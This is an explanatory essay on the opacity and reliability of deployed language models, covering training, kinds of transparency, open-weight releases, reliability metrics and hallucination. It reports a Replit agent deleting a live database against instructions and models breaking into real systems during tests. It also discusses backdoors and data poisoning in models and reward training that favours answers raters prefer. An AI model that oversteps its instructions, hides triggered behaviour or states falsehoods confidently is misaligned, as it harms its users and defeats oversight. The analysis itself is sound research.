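# Opacity and Reliability of Deployed AI Models as Conditions for Their Adoption

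## How a deployed language model is made and what its users cannot see

A large language model is a neural network, a program that does very large amounts of simple arithmetic. Its developer trains it on text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies, hospitals, banks and governments use them to draft documents, write software, search records and advise staff. Nobody can fully explain how the models produce their outputs, developers withhold much of what they know about them, and the models sometimes fail without warning.

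Someone who calls a language model opaque may mean that its details are a trade secret, that no human can read its mathematics, or that the product behaved differently last week. These problems have different remedies. Many people conclude that models must become transparent and reliable before anyone adopts them where mistakes have serious consequences, but whether that follows depends on what those words mean. Responsibility is also divided between two organisations. The developer (Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, for instance) trains the model. The deployer, perhaps a hospital or a bank, uses it in its own work and usually knows far less about it.

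### How training produces a model

Training starts from prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns any run of tokens into a probability for each token that might come next. The result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which hold arbitrary values at the start. Write θ for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, …, x_T for the tokens of a text. The training software looks for weights that make this quantity small:

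L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one of 0.01 adds 4.6, so a confident mistake raises L considerably. The software uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower L. It moves all the weights a small step in those directions and repeats with the next batch of text, so nobody chooses the value of any weight.

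Few developers describe the process in numbers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception and documents six models. The largest has about 379 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to produce each token. The team first trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computing power. The team then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of work by agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. During this second stage, the team also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

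The team then trained a separate version of the model for each of five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version practised in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user. A program scored the outcomes, and the training software adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five versions into one by arithmetic on their weights, which took a few minutes. In tests, the merged model kept most of each version's gains. Finally, the team trained it on worked demonstrations, which dealt with gaps the tests had exposed.

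Developers also train language models on human ratings, and the appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual steps. People rank a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. The process therefore rewards answers that raters are predicted to prefer, which may not be true or useful.

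A very small network shows how numbers determine a model's behaviour. Suppose a network takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight of 1, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 0.5 instead, it computes "or". Anyone can see that this one number makes the difference, but nobody can see what makes the difference among 379 billion numbers. Reading them at one per second would take about 12,000 years and yield only a list of unlabelled decimals.

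In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced certain words rather than others. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Repairs differ too, since a programmer looks for the faulty line of code, while a model's developers can train it further. The K2 Team found that its smaller models tended to fall into repetitive loops after extensive training on long tasks. It collected examples of the looping and trained the models a little more to favour other continuations.

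### How a model becomes a product

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model, hidden instructions, tools, filters and updates. The developer or deployer places the hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. These instructions may set a tone, forbid a subject or supply facts about a customer, and users normally don't see them. Tools let the model search the web, open files or run code, so an answer can depend on a web page that has recently changed.

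A deployed system can also include filters and routing between models. Anthropic documents both for its Claude Fable models in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Automated checks on every request cover everything that reaches the model, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. These checks are classifiers, which *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect requests for restricted tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, the software may re-run the request on a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice appears, a label names the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

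When companies connect their own software to Fable through a programming interface, automatic switching to Opus is off unless they configure it, and a blocked request returns a code indicating why it was stopped. Two organisations that both report using "Fable" may therefore be running different systems, since a blocked request can get an answer from Opus in one and no answer in the other.

### What opacity is

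A system is opaque to a person when that person cannot find out something they need to know about it. Opacity therefore depends on the person, the system and the fact in question. For example, a developer's engineers can read a product's hidden instructions, but a nurse using the product cannot. Neither the engineers nor the nurse can say why the model preferred one word to another. Calling the product opaque without specifying to whom and about what conflates these two situations. Transparency likewise depends on the fact and the audience.

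The philosopher Paul Humphreys offered a stricter definition in 2009, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys was right to tie opacity to a person and a time. But the word "all" makes nearly every machine opaque to nearly everyone, and the definition also counts a process as opaque to a user who could look up the missing information but has not. Decisions about adoption should depend on whether the person could find out the specific information they need.

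Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret. The viewer may lack the skill to understand what is in plain sight, as most people do with computer code. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to understand, because a learned procedure that adjusts a huge number of quantities at once need not follow the kind of steps people use to reason. A commercial language model is opaque in all three ways, which is one reason arguments about it so often shift from one complaint to another.

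In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) asked what remains hidden even from competent people with full access to a system. She distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

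Each kind of transparency can be missing while the others are present, and Creel supports this with cases from science. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, and computed it with two standard software packages. The results disagreed, and the comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not noticed. Knowing the algorithm had not revealed these errors because they lay in how the code implemented it. Telescopes on high-altitude balloons illustrate the remaining kind of failure, since cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this corruption.

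Describing language models requires a distinction that Creel makes in a note between two algorithms in a learning system, the one that does the learning and the one that the learning produces. Textbooks explain the learning algorithm, which lowers L, but nobody has a readable version of the algorithm it produces, which is stored in the weights. An engineer who has the weights and an input can reproduce every multiplication behind an answer without understanding what procedure the multiplications carry out. Creel makes the same point about neural networks that classify images, saying that one may be able to trace each unit's response, at least in a small network, without learning how much each unit contributed or why the classification was correct.

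### Three hard examples

#### A model that anyone can download and nobody can read

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights instead of keeping them secret, so anybody with enough hardware can run, alter and examine the model. The largest K2-Horizon model is a 758-gigabyte download. A hospital's lawyer lacks the skill to do much with such a file, but the hospital can hire or train an engineer who has it. The model's complexity still limits what the engineer can understand. Only research into what the learned numbers do can overcome this obstacle, and so far it has explained only part of how they work.

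Outsiders need a model's training data, or at least a full account of it, to know what the model learned from, but developers tend to withhold this even when they release the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the definition of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard meaning of "open source". The OSI argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give people the access they need to study and modify a system. People also disagree about what counts as the source. The European Open Source AI Index notes that some would settle for the training code, while others consider the training data just as crucial.

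Mozilla's count is easy to overread because it covers only "notable" releases. The report's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen model families as fully transparent as of October 2026, though three of them have gaps in their data. K2-Horizon came out after Mozilla's count, with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of its models and the logs of 58 training runs. Its published data come only from the first stage of training. For the later stages, the team released software that users would have to run to generate the data. Developers can evidently publish far more than most do, but they also have reasons not to. Anyone can search an open dataset for copyrighted or personal material, and Zingg and colleagues report that legal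 uncertainty has already reduced the publication of training data.

Publishing the training data fully answers some questions. For example, anyone can search the data for questions from a standard test on which the developer reports a score. But the data doesn't explain why the model summarized a particular patient's notes as it did. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* objects in general terms to the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A model with open weights is a nearly pure example of a system that people can see without knowing how it works.

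#### A secret formula that a child could follow

Suppose a court scores defendants for the risk of reoffending, adding two points for each previous arrest and three for being under twenty-five. A score of eight or more triggers a warning to the judge. The formula is simple, but the company that sells it keeps it confidential, so defendants can find out nothing about it. The opacity comes entirely from secrecy, and publishing a single page would end it without any research. Judges might still need some teaching, since a judge who had read the page could mistake eight points for an eighty per cent chance of reoffending.

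Publishing the formula would not, however, tell a defendant everything they need to know. Creel discusses real risk scores that rely on records of previous arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the data will be biased, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show it. A defendant would need to know how the data was produced and how the software uses it, which falls under what Creel calls run transparency. An adopter who chooses a simple model to avoid opacity therefore removes only the opacity that comes from complexity, and the person being scored may still not know the fact that matters most to them.

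#### A product that changes overnight and keeps its name

Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published that day, listed three blocked areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. Anthropic's apps sent blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8, according to a company statement that Constellation Research quoted at the time.

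A further restriction appeared in neither the list nor the notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the product's 319-page system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards) stated that Fable would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the company apologised and said that it would make the restriction visible. The episode shows why the definition of opacity needs its blanks, since the policy was public but users could not tell whether it had affected a given answer. Nearly all the affected requests would come from people who work in AI development, so the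 restriction would affect a larger share of their requests than the overall figure suggests.

Anthropic made more changes under the same name. Its help page now lists AI development among the areas where the switch to another model is visible. The fallback is Opus 5 for biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The page also records an update to the biology classifier on 6 August 2026, which reached Anthropic's own platforms first, with those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until the update reached those platforms, how "Fable 5" handled a toxicology question could depend on which company the customer bought it from. Goldman reports that users had also complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which they said had made it worse.

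The deployer here lacks what Creel calls run transparency, because it cannot tell which model, filters and instructions produced a given output on a given day. Creel had scientific computing in mind, but the category fits. A drug company that tested Fable 5 in July has a result only for the system as it was in July. The remedy is a dated notice of each change, naming the altered part and the platforms it has reached, and a label on each answer identifying the model that produced it. Anthropic's apps now provide that label. Publishing the weights would not have helped, because they may not have changed, and neither would teaching the staff more about neural networks.

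A notice stating that the biology filter changed on 6 August would give an attacker very little, but the drug company would know to repeat its tests. Developers who object that such notices help attackers have a stronger case against publishing how a filter works, since Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails raises the success rate of attacks. A problem that is harder to solve is that notices may be incomplete, because the way models are made means the developer may not know everything an update has changed.

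### Does openness free users from trusting the developer?

*Can Open Be Too Open?*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, argues that a common case for open models, based on open-source software, fails even when a language model's weights, data and training code are all public. With open-source software, many people can inspect the code, and a suspicious user can rebuild the program from it and compare the result with the distributed version bit by bit, so a developer who hid something would risk exposure.

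Zingg and colleagues centre their argument on a dishonest developer who plants a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. Users can look for a backdoor in software by reading the code, but the paper argues that a model's weights show no clear link to its behaviour and that its training data are too vast to search in the necessary depth. Earlier studies it reviews found that a few poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and one showed in theory that backdoors can be undetectable even to people who hold the weights. Users cannot settle the matter by rebuilding the model, because retraining costs too much and never produces quite the same weights twice. They must therefore trust the developer that the published weights came from the published data and code, and that the data contain no concealed poison. They must also partly trust the developers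 of any closed models that generated some of those data.

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in software by changing a few lines, but light repairs to a model often hide the flaw without removing it, and thorough repair can mean retraining. A software patch also protects whoever installs it, whereas a person who wants a model's help in making a weapon will keep the old version. Because published weights also let an attacker remove safety training cheaply, Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness can currently favour attackers.

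Much of this is sound, especially the point about backdoors. But the comparison with open-source programs is weak, because a bank deciding what to adopt chooses between an open model and a closed one. The paper's table of trust assumptions favours the open model. A user of a closed model can only send questions and study the answers. A user of a fully open one can also verify that the file is the published file, inspect the code, search the data, probe the weights and retrain portions as a spot check. A dishonest developer must get past all of these checks. The paper also concedes that a closed provider may serve a different model from the one it advertises, or change it later, while a user who runs a published model locally knows which model is running. Open weights therefore remove a large part of the problem of products that change overnight.

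The paper also presents open-source software more favourably than its own evidence supports. According to the same table, users of open software still have to trust its dependencies, its build tools and the diligence of its reviewers. One study the paper cites found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. If people find openness worth having in software that falls short of the ideal, models that fall further short may be worth opening too. The claim that the balance currently favours attackers is a judgement Zingg and colleagues drew from other people's experiments. They took no measurements of their own, and they ask future researchers to quantify the added risk. Some of that risk falls on the public rather than the adopter. A stranger's misuse of a stripped copy does not make the bank's copy less trustworthy, although attacks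 the stranger develops using the weights might also succeed against the bank.

The claim about rebuilding looks the least likely to last. Retraining gives different weights partly because computers round numbers. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long sums in different orders, and the discrepancies accumulate over a training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed them by fixing the order of every sum on all hardware, the rules for random numbers, and the sequence of the training text. They then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on six machines over about a month, and published its data, its code and a digital fingerprint of every step. Anyone with an ordinary computer can replay a step and check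 that the result matches to the last bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so the scheme relies on many volunteers who each certify a few steps.

Zingg and colleagues reply, correctly, that this work does not yet extend to the largest models. Reproducible training cost Donaghy and colleagues about five times as much as training with optimised standard software. Their model was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower. But the fivefold cost at small scale is an engineering problem that could in principle be reduced. The scheme also covers only the first stage of training, and the library that fixes the order of the sums is proprietary to Gensyn, the company behind the project. Replaying the training would also reproduce the effect of any poisoned document in the published data, so a user could be certain what the model had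 learned from and still miss the backdoor.

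## What reliability means and how reliable current systems are

A bank that knows which model it is running still needs to know how that model will behave. Developers usually report an average score on a set of test tasks, but two systems with the same average can differ in ways that determine whether they are usable.

Suppose two agents each score 80 per cent. Agent A always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the others, while Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, Agent A has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding every time, because that is the chance of drawing a task it can solve. Agent B's chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

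A business could build a process around Agent A if it knew in advance which tasks A fails. An insurer that discovers that A mishandles claims in foreign currencies can send those claims to its staff. Without that knowledge, the insurer gets a fifth of its claims wrong, and running them again produces the same mistakes. Agent B is useful if the business has an easy and dependable way to check each result, such as automatic tests for a programmer's code. B can try again after a failed test, and at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2 per cent of the time. If checking takes as much effort as doing the work, B saves very little, since any of its answers could be wrong.

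Researchers use two measures to capture this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Agent A scores 80 per cent on both for any k. Agent B scores more than 99.99 per cent on pass@8 and 17 per cent on pass^8, so a developer who reports only pass@8 can make an erratic agent look almost perfect.

Real agents' failures seem to be partly random and partly fixed by the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Much of the failure that looks random in an average score therefore comes from a fixed set of tasks that the agent cannot do.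 An adopter can try to identify these tasks, although this takes many tests.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Agents built on language models have none of these. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, and nobody can list in advance all the web pages and requests it will meet.

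The Princeton University team looked instead at what aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries require of their systems, and found four recurring concerns. A consistent system behaves the same way when run again under the same conditions. A robust one keeps working when conditions change a little. A predictable one signals when it is likely to fail. A safe one, in the team's narrow sense, does limited harm when it fails. The team then defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

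| Dimension | Metric | How the team calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they used each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
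| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording but the same meaning |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
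| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

On outcome consistency, Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the metric is designed to exclude accuracy. The published scores are somewhat too high, since the team ran each task only five times and a few runs can agree by luck. Over five runs, Agent B would score 0.49 on average.

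Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70 per cent of the tasks for which it states 70 per cent confidence. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks could achieve perfect calibration by stating 80 per cent confidence every time, but this would not help a user choose which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both qualities. Before averaging, a wrong answer adds a penalty of 0.81 if given with 90 per cent confidence and 0.36 if given with 60 per cent confidence.

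The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Consistency is also an average, in which the two action metrics together have one third of the weight. The team reports safety separately because averaging it with the rest could hide a rare catastrophe.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the others.

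Besides the five identical runs, each agent ran five reworded versions of every task. The team also changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, lists accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent scores 0.80, mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents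 usually chose similar kinds of action across runs but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Agents handled broken tools well, and several lost no accuracy. Rewording the request reduced performance more, and scores for handling reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should get the same service, but some agents could not reliably provide it.

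Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve consistently. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 on the tracker, and the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest scores. On τ-bench, most agents' stated confidence did not predict whether they had succeeded, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. With most of these agents, a company that automated the confident cases and passed the doubtful ones to staff would be sorting its customers almost at random.

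How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and is already close to its maximum for many agents, so the overall score has limited room to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of perfection, and on that basis reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw scores. Between the agents ranked last and first for reliability, the failure rate falls from 83.3 to 25.4 per cent, a factor of 3.3, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4.

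High robustness scores also depend on which disturbances the testers choose. The Princeton team reordered data fields and changed date formats. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made heavier changes, such as renaming variables throughout a program or adding decoy functions to the documentation, and found that agents that tolerated reworded prompts were brittle when the structure of the task changed. An adopter should therefore test the software changes it expects to make rather than rely on a general robustness score.

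Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used two sets of tasks, with one software framework for each, and the language model that judges violations can be wrong. They also set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

The team also had to correct its original formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed even once. The 30 to 75 per cent range in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a post about the first version, comes from that original formula. After finding that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a stored file or copies on the web, the team closed those routes.

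The same post considers whether high enough accuracy would make reliability unimportant. A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, and perhaps a business could tolerate unpredictable failures if they happened only 1 per cent of the time. The three researchers think that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that language models are on course to reach it. This is a forecast, not a result of the study. The newest models on the tracker are from the generation of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no scores for Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5, so it cannot show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

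### Why long tasks fail more often

Small failure rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any failed step ruins the task, the agent has about a 49 per cent chance (0.99⁷⁰) of completing a 70-step task. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 7,000.

Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's tests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using minutes of human working time in place of steps. METR had measured how long people needed for 170 tasks, many of them in software, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute explained the results roughly as well as METR's curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An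 agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less.

Closer study did not support a constant failure rate. A constant rate implies that the task length for 80 per cent success is about a third of the length for 50 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Later analyses fitted curves in which the failure rate declines as a task goes on, and Zhao quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that this describes agents better. A declining rate means that failures are concentrated near the start, so they affect even short tasks. For leading models, one such analysis put the parameter that controls the decline between 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 means no decline. At 0.8, the task length for 99 per cent success is about 1/200 of the length for 50 per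 cent, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate.

Critics of the 0.99⁷⁰ calculation object that steps are neither equally hard nor independent. Unequal steps make little difference if every task contains the same mixture. If half the steps succeed 99.9 per cent of the time and the other half 97 per cent, an agent completes 70 of them about a third of the time, almost exactly the result of using the average success rate for every step. The result changes when some tasks are harder than others. If half of the tasks contain only easy steps and half only hard ones, the agent completes 93 per cent of the easy tasks and 12 per cent of the hard ones. The average is 53 per cent, but a company whose tasks are all hard should expect 12 per cent.

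Such a mixture can also make the failure rate appear to decline. After a few dozen steps, most of the runs still going are on easy tasks, so failures become rarer overall even though the failure rate hasn't fallen on any single task. Zhao proves that the kinds of curve fitted to METR's results cannot distinguish this from a real decline, or even rule out a failure rate that rises as a task goes on. Running each task several times helps, because the agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ.

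An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than a calculation that assumes independent errors, and one that builds on a mistaken assumption may do worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that average success across ten models fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones and 52.1 per cent on very long ones. The paper describes the decline as faster than independent errors would produce. This holds for one of its models, which scored 22.2 per cent on long tasks where the calculation predicted 33. But for the ten-model average, the same calculation predicts about 34 per cent on long tasks, well below the 50.5 per cent observed.

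Zhao's experiments found a more basic problem with the 99 per cent figure. Two open models worked through shorter and longer chains of steps that software could check. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the chain was longer. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect. An adopter who tests a model on short tasks may therefore overestimate its success rate on the same steps in a long task.

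### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays do not. A model can learn the form of a birthday statement from its training data, but if the data don't include a particular person's birthday, it has no way to tell the right date from the other 364. The team proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would wrongly classify statements as valid or invalid, apart from small correction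 terms. They also proved that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Both results hold even when the training data contain no errors.

These limits apply to a model before its later training, which can teach it to say "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore denies that hallucinations are inevitable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute models' continued guessing to the way the industry scores them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and loses nothing if it is wrong. The paper's 2025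 version found that nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

The researchers propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 this is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, which the 2025 version misprinted as 2. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 per cent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and declining have the same expected score.

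The team tested the idea on four models with 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure, from a standard test called SimpleQA. It also tried a simple remedy, having the model answer twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagree. The proportions below are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
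| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

The remedy reduced false answers in every model, but it also reduced correct ones. GPT-5's correct answers, for instance, fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would reject the change. When the questions stated how the test would score errors, the remedy raised every model's score. The models were also badly overconfident. When told in effect that they would lose 3 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by declining every question.

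This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful safeguard. The experiment did not address whether developers would produce more cautious models if the tests changed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that declines appropriately when the penalty is specified in a test might therefore still guess when a nurse asks about a dose.

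### How often it happens

Figures for newer models are less solid. The website Live in the Future relays results from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, with hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent right, so it gave false answers to about 37 per cent of all questions. The website wrongly treats the 86 per cent as a share of all questions when it reports that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct figure is about 0.65.

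The rate of false answers also varies greatly with the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented names of microbe species. The models could answer "NA" if they did not recognise a name, but they described the imaginary species as if they were real in 33.6 per cent of cases, with rates for individual models from 0.5 to 92 per cent. The best result came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, so a model does not have to be large to be cautious. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5 per cent of the names, although it gave false answers to 44 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will mislead its staff has to test it on the staff's own questions.

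AI models are well known for inventing references. Rarity does not explain this, because books and articles usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less dependable store of titles than a database. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and in 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two of them and their firm. The lawyers relied on the output even though they could easily have exposed the inventions by searching a legal database.

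Customers often have no such check. Rabanser and colleagues report that Air Canada's chatbot told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow one. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

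### How much harm a failure does

Two agents that fail equally often can do very different amounts of damage. One might put files in the wrong folder, where someone can quickly find them, while the other permanently deletes them. In the Princeton tests, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

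The study's safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Minor violations have a weight of 0.25 and the most serious have a weight of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the most serious kind in 1 per cent. Few businesses would regard these agents as equally safe. An adopter should ask how many violations occurred at each level of severity and what the worst one was.

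Serious failures have occurred outside the Princeton tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

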